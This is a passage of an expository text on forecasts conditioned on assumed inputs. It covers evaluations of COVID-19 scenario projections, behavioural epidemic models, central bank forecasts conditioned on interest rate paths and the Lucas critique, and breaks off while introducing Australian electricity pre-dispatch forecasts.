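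Inputs that nobody controls can still be useful. Runge and colleagues list six purposes for scenarios. Besides choosing between actions, these include scanning for distant threats and finding out which uncertainties matter most. A hospital can use a scenario with a severe variant to plan its spare beds, but it also needs some idea of how likely that variant is.

### How often the scenarios matched events

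The Hub completed 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022 and published 14 of them. The coordinators usually chose the two levels of an axis so that the true value would fall between them. The 14 published rounds had 28 axes. Howerton and colleagues found data to check 19 of these, and the true value fell between the two levels in 14.

All five failures were about vaccine uptake. The levels bracketed the actual value on six of the eleven uptake axes and on all eight biological ones. Uptake was above both levels in Round 7 and below both in Round 16. Early uptake also depended on the supply of doses, so not every failure came from misjudging people's willingness to be vaccinated. Still, the coordinators had more trouble with how many people would get vaccinated than with the properties of a new virus.

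The scenarios anticipated biology less well than the score of eight out of eight suggests. An axis passed if its levels bracketed most published estimates of a quantity such as a variant's transmissibility, and the test covered only variants that the coordinators already knew about. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that no scenario had included became dominant or otherwise invalidated the assumptions. This happened a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16 weeks into the projection. From Round 13, the scenarios included a hypothetical variant that could escape immunity. Howerton and colleagues treated these rounds as valid throughout, although they had no data to check the degree of escape.

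The evaluators could not check the assumptions about restrictions in the early rounds either. Records of official policies and people's movements existed, but none measured compliance in the detail the scenarios specified. The evaluation therefore provides the least evidence about the scenario inputs that described everyday caution.

### Plausible scenario-weeks

Howerton and colleagues scored projections only in what they called plausible scenario-weeks, the weeks in which a projection's assumptions were still close to reality, so as not to penalise the models for wrong scenarios. Adjusting for forcing served a similar purpose in the evaluation of old warming projections.

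They first removed the 79 of 400 projection weeks that came after an unexpected variant had reached 50% of national cases. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the recorded uptake and the published estimates for the variant. In the example above, if 78% of people accepted the vaccine and the variant spread easily, only scenario B would count. If one of the axes could not be checked, they kept both of its levels with equal weight. This procedure kept about 31% of all scenario-weeks.

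This removes only part of the scenario error, because the nearest scenario may still differ from what happened. Howerton and Lessler later tested the method on a simulated epidemic in 50 places, where they knew what would have happened at any level of vaccination. The scenarios assumed 30% and 50% uptake, and actual uptake was somewhere in between. In every place nearest to the 30% scenario, more people were vaccinated than the scenario assumed, so fewer were infected than a perfect model would have projected. Good models' projections therefore looked too pessimistic in those places. They looked too optimistic in places nearest to the 50% scenario, where fewer people were vaccinated than assumed.

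Howerton and Lessler's other two methods did better in the simulation. Rerunning the models gave an error distribution statistically indistinguishable from the true one in 14 of 20 cases, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10 of 20. Both methods benefited from perfect data and from models that closely resembled the simulated epidemic. Rerunning old models also requires modellers to ignore everything they have learned since, and they may have reasons to want a good score.

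### How accurate the projections were

Howerton and colleagues measured error with the weighted interval score, which penalises projections for being vague as well as for being wrong. Lower scores are better. For each of a projection's eleven intervals, the score adds a fraction of the interval's width to the distance, if any, by which the true number fell outside it. For a 95% interval the fraction is one fortieth, so an interval from 300 to 500 admissions adds 5 to the total if the true number is 450, and 65 if it is 560.

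Researchers compared the Hub's pooled projections with a naive model, which assumes that the latest numbers will continue unchanged, and with pooled forecasts that other teams had made four weeks before each date. An error ratio below 1 means the Hub had the smaller error.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number inside the pooled 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
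| The same for a typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error relative to the naive model | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Pooling the teams' projections made them much more reliable, though still overconfident. A typical team's 95% interval missed the true number more than half the time, while the pooled interval missed it about one time in five. The pooled projections also ranked in the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons.

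The error for cases was on average 46% below the naive model's, but it varied widely between rounds, from 0.14 times the naive model's error in the best round to 3.33 times in the worst. In the worst round, officials would have done far better to assume that nothing would change.

The four-week forecasts were more accurate overall than the Hub's projections, which is unsurprising because the forecasters had much newer data. A projection made five months ahead was compared with a forecast made four months later. The comparison suggests that a hospital planning next month's staffing should use the forecast. It doesn't show whether a five-month forecast would have been more accurate than the Hub's projections, because it included no such forecast.

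The projections were poor at anticipating when the epidemic would grow. Howerton and colleagues classified each week as rising, flat or falling compared with two weeks earlier. The middle projection had the right direction 43% of the time, the same as the four-week forecasts and somewhat better than the 33% expected from guessing. But it identified only 24% of increases and projected a fall for another 23%. Officials who used the 95th percentile instead would have caught 46% of increases, but with more false alarms.

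These scores probably overstate the Hub's accuracy, because Howerton and colleagues chose the plausible scenario-weeks afterwards. A forecaster gives one answer, but the Hub gave four and was scored on the one or two whose assumptions turned out to be most accurate. The advantage is limited because they selected scenarios by comparing assumptions with events, not by finding the smallest errors. Still, the 46% describes accuracy conditional on choosing those scenarios. An official reading the projections in February 2021 did not know which scenario to believe, and would probably have done worse if forced to choose one. Removing the weeks after a surprise variant also helped the Hub, since scores were the same or better without them in 64 of 84 comparisons.

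Selecting the plausible scenario-weeks allows a check on the models. If the models were good, projections from those weeks should have scored best, because their assumptions were closest to the truth. This happened in 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, projections with less accurate assumptions scored better, which suggests that errors in the models offset errors in the scenarios.

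### The Delta wave

The Hub's projections scored worst in Rounds 6 and 7, which covered the Delta wave of 2021. They missed both the timing and the size of the wave, even though the scenarios were reasonably good. The ranges assumed in both rounds included how easily Delta actually spread, and those in Round 6 also included actual vaccine uptake.

Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and Delta differed from earlier variants in its severity and in the time between one infection and the next. People also changed their behaviour after cases fell in early summer. No scenario specified that change, so each team had to make its own assumption about it. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

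Whether the behavioural part counts as scenario error or model error depends on the definition. Howerton and Lessler point out that an assumption shared by all the scenarios can be treated as an axis with only one level, in which case the coordinators left out an important input, or as part of the model, in which case the modellers misjudged third-party behaviour. Howerton and Lessler recommend choosing the definition before a round begins, since it would otherwise be easy to pick the one that makes the models look better.

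The projections were much more accurate in the next two rounds, which covered Omicron. They captured the weekly course of the wave over three months and beat even the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. The coordinators had early data from South Africa, and Omicron infected people so easily despite earlier immunity that differences between populations mattered less. Howerton and colleagues also mention that people's behaviour was fairly stable at the time. They are not certain why these rounds succeeded, but one would expect the contrast with Delta if changes in behaviour caused much of the difficulty.

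### Models in which people react

A modeller can supply people's behaviour from outside or let the model calculate it from the state of the epidemic. The second approach is called behavioural feedback. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested how much it helps. They examined 490,210 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from 61 models, then built a very simple model of their own in which transmission falls as deaths rise:

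β = β₀ w / (1 + αf)^γ

Here β is the transmission rate, β₀ is its value when people see no risk, and w adjusts for the weather. The recent death rate as people perceive it, f, lags behind the real one, and α and γ set how strongly people respond. If αf is 0.5 and γ is 2, transmission falls to 1/1.5², or 44% of its usual level. The model allows people to become careful faster than they relax. It doesn't distinguish government restrictions from private caution, because both enter through the same formula.

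This simple model was the second most accurate for deaths more than five weeks ahead. Without the feedback, it did worse than most of the 61 models. Rahmandad and colleagues could find only one other model in the set that calculated people's reactions in this way. That model imposed restrictions when projected deaths passed 8 per million people per day.

Feedback also explains why a forecast of no change was hard to beat. When deaths rise, people take precautions until each infected person infects fewer than one other. Cases then fall, people relax, and infections grow again. This always pulls the average number of people each case infects back towards 1, where cases stay level. A forecast of no change is therefore a crude, unintended prediction of human behaviour.

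Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the events and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. Their data also end before Delta and before vaccination had much effect on deaths. The gain from adding feedback is more convincing than the model's ranking because they measured that gain by comparing two versions of the same model on the same data.

Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared two models with feedback to a third that used real data on behaviour. The data-driven model used Google's records of people's movements. If movement fell by 30%, for example, it reduced contacts to 0.7², or 49% of normal. One feedback model moved people into a more cautious group as reported deaths rose and let them gradually return later. The other reduced transmission directly in response to deaths. They fitted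 all three to the first wave in nine places, including London, Bogotá and New York.

The model with a cautious group had the smallest typical error in seven of the nine places, even though the movement model used data on people's actual movements. On a measure that penalises extra adjustable parameters, the cautious-group model did best in only four places and the movement model in the other five. In forecasts up to four weeks ahead, the typical error was 64% of a no-change forecast's for the cautious-group model, 67% for the movement model and 83% for the third model. The movement model was at a disadvantage in these forecasts because the researchers didn't know people's future movements and had to assume no change from the latest data.

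Phone records are also only a proxy for the contacts that spread disease, so a scenario input based on them can be accurate and still not measure those contacts. In Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, movement dropped in early 2020 while deaths kept rising, and the movement model placed the turning point too early.

A more serious problem for scenario users is that models with a similar fit can give very different estimates of how contagious the disease is. For Santiago de Chile, the movement model estimated that each case would infect 4.2 others in a population with no immunity or precautions, while the other two estimated about 1.8 to 1.9. Projections of what would happen if everyone stopped being careful would therefore differ greatly. The three models also don't separate the effect of official orders from that of fear, so a government couldn't use any of them to estimate what an order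 alone would achieve.

A model that leaves behaviour out of its equations still makes an implicit assumption about it through the fitted transmission rate, which becomes wrong when people's habits change. If people become more careful during a wave, the effect in a model with a constant transmission rate would be mistaken for something else, such as a less infectious virus. In *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025) used deaths from 30 US locations to compare a model of this kind with three versions that include behaviour. They conclude that standard models misestimate both how transmissible a disease is and how many people it will eventually infect.

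The behavioural rules that improved these forecasts contain very little information about people. Rahmandad and colleagues needed only two numbers for the strength of the response and two for its delay, fitted separately for each state. Their model predicts the average caution of a population and does not represent why any particular person stays at home.

### What the booster decision needed

In September 2022 the United States began recommending bivalent boosters, which target two strains of the virus, to a wide range of ages. Rounds 14 and 15 of the Hub directly informed this decision. Officials needed to know how many admissions and deaths the boosters would prevent, which is the difference between two projections. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation compared each projection with what happened but did not test the differences between projections.

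Projections can be inaccurate while the difference between two scenarios is still useful. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospital admissions without boosters and 800 with them, but the true figures would have been 800 and 640. Both projections and the estimated benefit of 200 are 25% too high, but boosters are still clearly worthwhile. A projection can also match the observed admissions when the estimated benefit is wrong. Suppose officials approve boosters and there are 800 admissions, as projected. If there would have been 820 without boosters, they prevented only 20 admissions instead of the projected 200.

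The Hub's usual calculation is of little help in judging this uncertainty. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*, which reports a Delta round, calculates the cases that more vaccination would avert by subtracting one scenario's pooled median from the other's. The intervals around the two medians do not give the uncertainty of the difference. An error that raises both projections equally widens the gap between projection and reality but cancels out in the subtraction, while a wrong assumption about the vaccine affects the difference directly.

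Behavioural feedback could also change the difference between the scenarios. If boosters reduce deaths, people may become less careful, and the extra contacts would cancel part of the benefit. A model that holds caution fixed in both scenarios would then overestimate how many admissions boosters prevent. The recommendation might still be right, because people would gain some freedom as well as some protection.

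One could test the differences by comparing states with high and low booster uptake, but uptake is not random. People in a state with higher uptake may also be more cautious in other ways, or older on average, and both are confounders, like the ice in the gritting example. Howerton and Lessler found that their estimates from other places depended heavily on including such local circumstances.

The Delta projections had inaccurate numbers, but they showed in time that cases would probably surge again. A health department could have used that warning to make a good decision about keeping its testing sites open, even without an accurate date or size for the peak.

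### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

More recent projections have also been more accurate about some features of an epidemic than others. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) describes projections that ranged from a 31% fall to a 55% rise in combined admissions for the three diseases, depending on variants and vaccine uptake. They captured the combined winter peak but missed the several waves of COVID-19.

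The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar experience with its own model, which is separate from the Hub. In August 2025 it published two scenarios for the coming winter, one with a new variant that partly escaped immunity and one without. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the projections were within about a week of the actual COVID-19 peak but overestimated its size. Admissions peaked at 2.0 per 100,000 people, less than half the previous winter's 4.2.

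No variant of that kind had become common by May 2026, so the scenario without one was close to what happened, and its assumption about variants cannot explain the miss. The agency suggests that a large summer wave had left many people immune, or that infections had become milder. Hospitals may also have tested and reported less, which would put part of the error in the data. That last explanation also involves behaviour, since the number of recorded cases depends on how often doctors test.

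Scenario designers have also moved closer to decisions that health agencies can make. The Hub's nineteenth round, described in *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (2026), compared five scenarios to study both the timing and coverage of vaccination. In ECDC's *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)*, a European hub compared two ways of protecting newborns from respiratory syncytial virus with having no universal programme. A government can introduce such a programme, and the teams ran each option at high and low coverage to allow for parents' response.

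*Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* (Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method that would let users update the scenario weights during a season. The method takes the individual curves that teams submitted for influenza and keeps those that fit the admissions recorded so far. Each scenario's share of the remaining curves becomes its probability, the p(s) that projections normally leave out. In the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, the method produced more accurate projections than the original pool and identified the most likely scenario early in the season.

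Fiandrino and colleagues tested the method on past seasons, so its value in real time is still unknown. The weights depend on how well each curve matches the admissions, and a curve can match for the wrong reason. If a model underestimates how fast influenza spreads, its scenario with low vaccine uptake may fit best in a winter when uptake was high. The weighted forecast could still be accurate, but a health agency that took the weights as evidence about uptake would be misled.

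## Central bank forecasts conditioned on an interest rate path

A central bank raises or lowers a short-term interest rate to keep inflation near a target, which is 2% in Britain and the euro area. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly, but the full effect can take a year or longer. The bank therefore has to forecast inflation well ahead. Unlike a climate projection, this forecast depends on the forecasting institution's own decisions, because the bank will set interest rates in the meantime.

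The bank only partly controls the rate path, because it sets the rate one meeting at a time and has to guess what it will choose next year. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted 8–1 to raise its interest rate, Bank Rate, to 4%. That month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) states that policy is "not on a pre-set path" and that the committee will respond to new evidence at each meeting.

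### Three assumptions about future rates

Central banks have filled this gap in three ways, which Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013), in *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*, trace through the banks' own publications:

| Assumption | Where the path comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Today's rate, held for the whole forecast | European Central Bank until early 2006, Sweden until 2005 |
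| Market path | The future rates implied by bond and money markets | European Central Bank and Bank of Japan from 2006 |
| Own path | The rates the bank itself expects to set | New Zealand from 1997, Norway from 2005, US Federal Reserve from 2007 |

A central bank forecast that assumes a constant interest rate or the path implied by markets is a projection, since the bank may not intend to follow that path. When the bank uses the path it expects to set, it also predicts its own decisions, so the result is a forecast in the full sense.

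Academic economists have mostly favoured using the bank's own rate path. Jordi Galí, for example, sees no clear reason for a bank to base projections on a rule other than the one it follows, since that rule would also give the most accurate forecasts. Charles Goodhart objected that the public could mistake a published path for a promise. He called the market path "a brilliant compromise" because it is more believable than a constant rate and does not commit the bank to anything.

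### A test in Britain and Brazil

If the bank's own path is the most realistic assumption, it should give the most accurate forecasts, followed by the market path and then the constant rate. This is hard to test because central banks differ in much more than their rate assumptions, and when one bank switches assumptions, its forecasts before and after the switch cover different periods. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld avoided both problems by studying two banks that published constant-rate and market-path forecasts side by side. The Bank of England has done so since 1998, for inflation and economic growth, and the Banco Central do Brasil since 1999, for inflation.

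They used 36 quarterly rounds of British forecasts from the 2000s, covering the current quarter to two years ahead, and up to 47 rounds from Brazil, covering up to five quarters ahead. Neither bank published forecasts conditioned on its own interest rate path, so the researchers estimated the Bank of England's path. They measured how far market interest rates moved on the days of the Bank's decisions and added these surprises to the path markets had expected. They then used the differences between the Bank's two published forecasts to work out what the new path implied for inflation and growth.

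The table gives the typical size of the British errors in percentage points (the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight).

| | Constant rate | Market path | Estimated own path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Rate, one year ahead | 1.54 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| Bank Rate, two years ahead | 2.43 | 2.40 | 2.34 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
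| Growth, one year ahead | 2.21 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| Growth, two years ahead | 2.92 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

The three assumptions ranked as expected for Bank Rate itself, but the differences between them were not statistically significant for either Bank Rate or inflation. Growth forecasts were slightly better with the constant rate. In Brazil, inflation forecasts five quarters ahead missed by about 4.2 points when they assumed a constant rate and 4.0 when they assumed the market path, and this difference was not significant either.

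For growth, three of the 90 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the four or five that chance alone would produce. Two of the three favoured the supposedly worse assumption. The researchers had split the constant and market paths into versions from just before and just after each decision, which gave five versions in all, and so ten pairs to compare at each of nine horizons.

The differences were small partly because all the paths predicted Bank Rate poorly. Forecasters did not foresee the financial crisis, during which the Bank cut the rate by 1.5 percentage points on a single day in November 2008. Another reason is that interest rates take time to affect inflation. Up to three quarters ahead, the inflation forecasts based on the two published rate assumptions were almost perfectly correlated, and even at two years the correlation was 0.89. The Bank may also have misjudged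 how strongly inflation responds to its rate, in which case a better path for the rate would not necessarily improve the inflation forecast.

Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld concede that their tests could easily miss a real difference because the sample is small. But they argue that an assumption cannot matter much in practice if ten years of data are too few to detect its effect, especially when many of the differences are in the opposite direction from the one expected.

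This finding concerns how well the forecasts matched events, and it is very weak evidence about their conditional accuracy. If interest rates had no effect on anything in a model, its forecasts would be identical on all three paths and therefore equally accurate, but the model would be useless to a committee deciding whether to raise the rate.

### Oil prices and other assumptions

Central bank forecasters take other inputs as given besides interest rates. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, makes assumptions about oil prices, exchange rates, share prices, food prices and demand from abroad. In *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024) estimated the inflation its staff would have projected if they had known how these inputs would turn out. To do this, they multiplied the error in each assumption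 by that assumption's effect on inflation in the bank's forecasting models at the time, and subtracted the result from the error in the inflation projection.

For 2012 to early 2024, correcting all the assumptions reduced the typical inflation forecast error by 29% one year ahead and 40% two years ahead. Correcting oil prices alone reduced it by 16% and 17%, and correcting all the market-based assumptions (oil prices, interest rates, exchange rates and share prices) reduced it by 20% and 19%. Chahad and colleagues give no separate figure for interest rates. But the market-based assumptions other than oil added only two to four percentage points, so knowing the bank's own future rate exactly would probably have helped little.

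The share was larger when inflation surged after the pandemic. In 2022, ECB staff attributed about three-quarters of their recent errors to the assumptions, mainly those about energy prices. A year later, the share due to energy prices was still significant but falling (ECB, 2023). Private forecasters also make errors because of mistaken assumptions, even in calmer times. Glas and Heinisch (2021), in *Conditional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied several thousand predictions for the euro area from 2002 to 2019 and found that mistaken assumptions explained 30–50% of the variation in forecast errors. Assumptions about oil prices mattered most for inflation forecasts, and those about interest rates for growth and unemployment forecasts.

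British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of that miss to energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. To measure the effect of errors in the assumptions, staff took the gaps between the assumed and actual paths for energy, interest rates, the exchange rate and government budgets, and ran them through the models behind the August 2021 forecast, according to a footnote in *Central reservations*, a speech by the committee member Alan Taylor. Howerton and Lessler recommend the same remedy for epidemic models. Bank Rate rose further than markets had expected, which reduced inflation, so the error in the rate assumption partly offset the others.

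Taylor defends such forecasts as "what-if" exercises, but that defence doesn't cover the Bank's errors after 2022, when its medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly too low. External shocks cannot fully explain these errors. The Bank suspects that workers obtained higher pay to make up for higher prices, and that firms then raised prices again to cover the pay. These responses, which economists call second-round effects, are decisions by third parties that an interest rate path doesn't specify.

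### Two reasons for the same interest rate

A central bank usually raises its rate because it expects inflation, so high rates and high inflation often occur together even though higher rates reduce inflation. An invented economy with two kinds of surprise shows the effect on a forecast. Let d be an unexpected rise in demand, and let m be a policy shock, meaning a rate change that the bank's usual response to the economy doesn't explain. In percentage points away from normal:

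r = d + m

inflation = d − 0.5m

The central bank habitually raises the interest rate r one for one with demand d. Higher demand raises inflation even after this response, while a policy shock m lowers it. Suppose d and m are independent and have the same variance, which can be set to 1.

Someone who sees that the rate is one point above normal, and knows nothing else, should predict inflation from the usual regression formula:

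cov(inflation, r) / var(r) = (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 1) = +0.25

The most likely explanation of r = 1 is that demand and policy each contribute half. Then d = m = 0.5, and conditioning on the rate again gives inflation of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. If the bank instead intervenes, raising the rate by one point through a policy shock alone, then d = 0, m = 1, and inflation is −0.5. A committee that used +0.25 to judge a rate rise would get the sign of its effect on inflation wrong.

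The same choice arises in the models economists use for conditional forecasts. A vector autoregression predicts several economic series together from their past values. *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Waggoner and Zha, 1999) shows how to calculate the full range of outcomes from such a model when the user fixes the future path of one series, such as the interest rate. The method considers every combination of shocks that would produce that path and weights each by its probability. In the invented economy, it gives +0.25. It can be used without knowing which shocks are policy and which are demand, so it also cannot isolate the policy's effect.

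Structural scenario analysis, set out by Juan Antolín-Díaz, Ivan Petrella and Juan Rubio-Ramírez in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (2021), adds that choice. The user specifies both the path and which shocks may depart from their normal behaviour to produce it. For r = 1, allowing only policy shocks gives −0.5, and allowing only demand shocks gives +1. The method also measures how unusual the required shocks are, which helps identify scenarios too far-fetched to trust. Its reliability depends on the assumptions used to separate one kind of shock from another, and economists often disagree about those.

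As in the gritting example, the conditional figure contains an implicit model of the bank's behaviour. If an extra point on the rate always lowers inflation by half a point, the second equation is equivalent to inflation = 1.5d − 0.5r. If the bank then starts to respond twice as strongly to demand, so that r = 2d + m, inflation becomes 0.5d − 0.5m. The conditional prediction for r = 1 falls from +0.25 to +0.1, while the effect of a policy shock is still −0.5.

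The raw data are even more misleading when policy is consistent. If policy shocks had only a tenth of the variance of demand shocks, the conditional prediction in the original economy would be about +0.86. The Bank of England's November report notes that estimated policy shocks in Britain have become much smaller over time, perhaps because the Bank has set rates more systematically since it adopted an inflation target in 1992. Small shocks are also harder to distinguish from noise, so economists have less evidence about the effects of a central bank's decisions when it sets rates consistently.

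A market path can bring the same confusion into an official forecast. The *Forecast Evaluation Report* gives the example of a government that everyone expects to spend more than it has announced. Traders expect the extra spending to raise interest rates, so the market path rises. But the Bank's forecast assumes that the government will keep to its announced plans, so it includes the higher rates without the spending that explains them, and predicts weaker growth.

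### The Lucas critique

So far the effect of a rate change has been a fixed number, −0.5. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that such numbers depend on the policy in force when economists estimated them. Households and firms base their plans on what they expect the authorities to do. When the authorities adopt a new rule, those plans change, and relationships estimated under the old rule may no longer hold.

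For example, suppose inflation is 4%, the target is 2%, and firms raise their prices by whatever inflation they expect. The central bank normally removes half of an overshoot within a year, so firms expect 3% and raise prices by 3%. In a model fitted to such years, half of any overshoot carries over into the next year. If the bank then commits to removing the whole overshoot within a year, and firms believe it, they will expect 2% and raise prices by 2%. The model will still predict 3%, because the firms' old expectations are built into it as a fixed feature of the economy.

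A forecaster who is given an interest rate path still has to model households and firms, and the path may not completely define the scenario. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld report that Galí showed a single path can lead to different forecasts depending on the policy rule behind it. For example, if the bank holds its rate at 4% for a year, firms' plans will depend on whether they think it will fight inflation later or has given up.

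The Bank of England has found signs of such changes in behaviour. In 2022, with inflation high and interest rates rising quickly, 36% of British firms in one survey changed their prices every month, compared with 22% in 2019. Several studies find that rate rises affected inflation unusually fast in 2021–23, and the Bank thinks one reason is that firms were paying closer attention to its decisions. It also warns that waiting for second-round effects to appear before responding may make them more likely. If so, the public reacts to the Bank's rule for setting rates as well as to the rates themselves.

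Forward-looking behaviour may also help explain why inflation is hard to forecast. Conrad, Enders and Müller (2025), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited*, found that beyond three quarters ahead, the ECB's projections were no more accurate than the long-run average of inflation. In their simulated economy, people who look ahead react to expected policy at once, so inflation returns to target sooner and there is less left to predict. When the researchers removed this behaviour from the simulation, inflation became much more predictable than it is in reality.

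If a central bank perfectly offset every foreseeable movement in inflation, no forecast could beat one that simply repeated the target. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld doubt that this is the main reason inflation forecasts in Britain have not done better. If it were, forecasts that assumed a constant interest rate should have been clearly worse than forecasts that used the Bank of England's own path, but they were not.

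### Modest interventions and new rules

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha replied to Lucas in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003) that not every decision changes what people believe about policy. Central banks often depart a little from their usual behaviour. If a proposed path requires only surprises of the usual size, people have no reason to conclude that the rule has changed, and the estimated relationships should hold well enough. Leeper and Zha judge whether a path is modest by comparing the effect of its surprises with the variation that policy shocks normally cause. Roughly, an effect within two standard deviations counts as modest.

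In the two-shock economy, a one-point rate increase is modest if policy shocks have a standard deviation of one point. If their standard deviation is 0.25 points, the same increase is four standard deviations, and firms would probably wonder whether the bank had changed its approach. Leeper and Zha found that many options the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but can still noticeably change the outlook.

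According to Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, the most popular way for central banks to produce model forecasts on an assumed path is now to add whatever sequence of unexpected policy shocks will keep the rate on that path. The result corresponds to the −0.5 in the example. The weakness is that a long path may require many surprises in the same direction. Holding the rate constant for two years while inflation climbs, for instance, would mean surprising the public quarter after quarter. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld cite work by Malin Adolfson and co-authors, who found that constant-rate forecasts are not necessarily modest.

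Leeper and Zha's argument does not cover a permanent change of rule. For that case, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf prove in *What Can Time-Series Evidence Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023) that, in a broad class of models, the measured effects of policy shocks are enough to calculate what would happen under a different rule.

The one-period economy illustrates the first step. Under the old rule, a demand shock of d = 1 leads to a rate of 1 and inflation of 1. Adding a policy shock of m = 1 gives the result under the stronger rule r = 2d. The rate rises to 2, as the new rule requires, and inflation falls to 0.5.

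In a real economy, firms that know the new rule would also expect different rates in later years. McKay and Wolf therefore combine the effects of surprises about today's rate with the effects of news about future rates. They choose the combination, all announced at the start, that makes the expected path satisfy the new rule at every future date. In their class of models, people respond to expected rates in the same way whether a rule or announcements produce them. The combined responses therefore match those under the new rule, so Lucas's objection no longer applies.

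The result requires an approximately linear economy, so it is better suited to changes in how strongly a bank reacts to inflation than to a radically new regime. It also excludes models in which people treat the bank's decision as evidence of something they cannot see, such as a recession that the bank has noticed first. Finally, it requires estimates of how people respond to news about rates at many different dates. Economists have only a few of these estimates, so they can usually satisfy the new rule only approximately.

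The Bank of England's November report points out that the policy shocks in most studies fade or reverse within a few quarters, while the Bank's responses to economic events usually last longer. A brief surprise may never affect the rates on two-year and five-year mortgages, so a lasting change could take longer to affect inflation than the studies suggest. The studies' estimates of the time to the peak effect range from about nine months to four years.

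With McKay and Wolf's approach, a forecast still depends on how people behave, but the forecaster needs to know much less about them. An economist can use the measured response of inflation to an announcement without knowing how any household or firm made its decision.

### The Bank of England since the Bernanke review

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, published a review of the Bank of England's forecasting. Among other things, he recommended that staff report significant errors and their sources, especially errors not caused by the standard assumptions. The Bank has since given its committee more analysis of risks and alternative policy paths. Its main forecast, which used to represent the committee's best collective judgement, is now a baseline that a majority of members consider reasonable.

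The Bank of England's November 2025 *Monetary Policy Report* combined a central projection with scenarios and an annex of policy simulations. In February 2026 the Bank described its scenarios as a way to consider how well different policy responses might perform. A war in the Middle East then made energy prices so uncertain that in April the Bank published three scenarios and no central projection. According to Taylor, the only recent precedent was May 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

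In the mildest of the three scenarios, energy prices followed the futures markets and weak spending prevented any second-round effects. Reuters (2026) reported that inflation in this scenario would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. Actual inflation had already reached 3.5% by September, after energy prices rose again, and the Bank now expects it to be about 5% in mid-2027.

The central projection returned in July, and in November the Bank published it with two alternatives. All three use the same market path, on which Bank Rate rises to 4.9% by the end of 2027:

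| | Assumptions | Inflation, end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | Energy follows futures prices, fairly strong second-round effects | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation | Dearer energy, stronger second-round effects | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Weaker demand | Energy follows futures prices, no second-round effects | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Using the same interest rates throughout makes the effects of energy prices, spending and wages easier to compare. But the committee would be unlikely to keep to one path across such different scenarios. The Bank therefore repeats each projection with two illustrative rules that let the rate respond. A Taylor-type rule sets the rate from the amount of spare capacity in the economy and from inflation excluding energy. The other sets the path that best balances inflation, output and the size of rate changes,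 using a formula for the committee's preferences to weigh them. In the adverse scenario, rates average 0.3 percentage points higher than in the central projection under the Taylor-type rule and 0.7 points higher under the other.

These simulations come closest to what a committee needs because they compare policies it could adopt, but they still depend on how the public would respond. To set the size of second-round effects in the central projection, the Bank drew on a model estimated over a period when households paid unusual attention to inflation, because it thinks they may be doing so again. The households and firms in its policy simulations also look ahead, so the interest rates assumed after 2029 can change the inflation projected before then.

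## Electricity grid forecasts conditioned on bids and dispatch schedules

Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM) covers five regions in the east and south of the country. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) decides which power stations and batteries run, and sets a price for each region every five minutes. It also publishes forecasts of dispatch schedules and prices, known as pre-dispatch. These forecasts use the bids that companies have submitted so far as the scenario input.

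A central bank has to guess what interest rate it will choose next year, whereas AEMO already has the companies' bids for the hours it is forecasting. But companies can revise those bids until just before dispatch, and the forecast often gives them a reason to.

### From bids to prices

In a bid, a power station offers quantities of electricity at ten different prices for each five-minute interval. The Australian Energy Regulator's *State of the energy market 2025* (2025) explains that batteries make offers both to charge and to discharge. Each company must fix its ten prices by 12:30 pm the day before. After that, it can still rebid, which means moving quantities between those prices.

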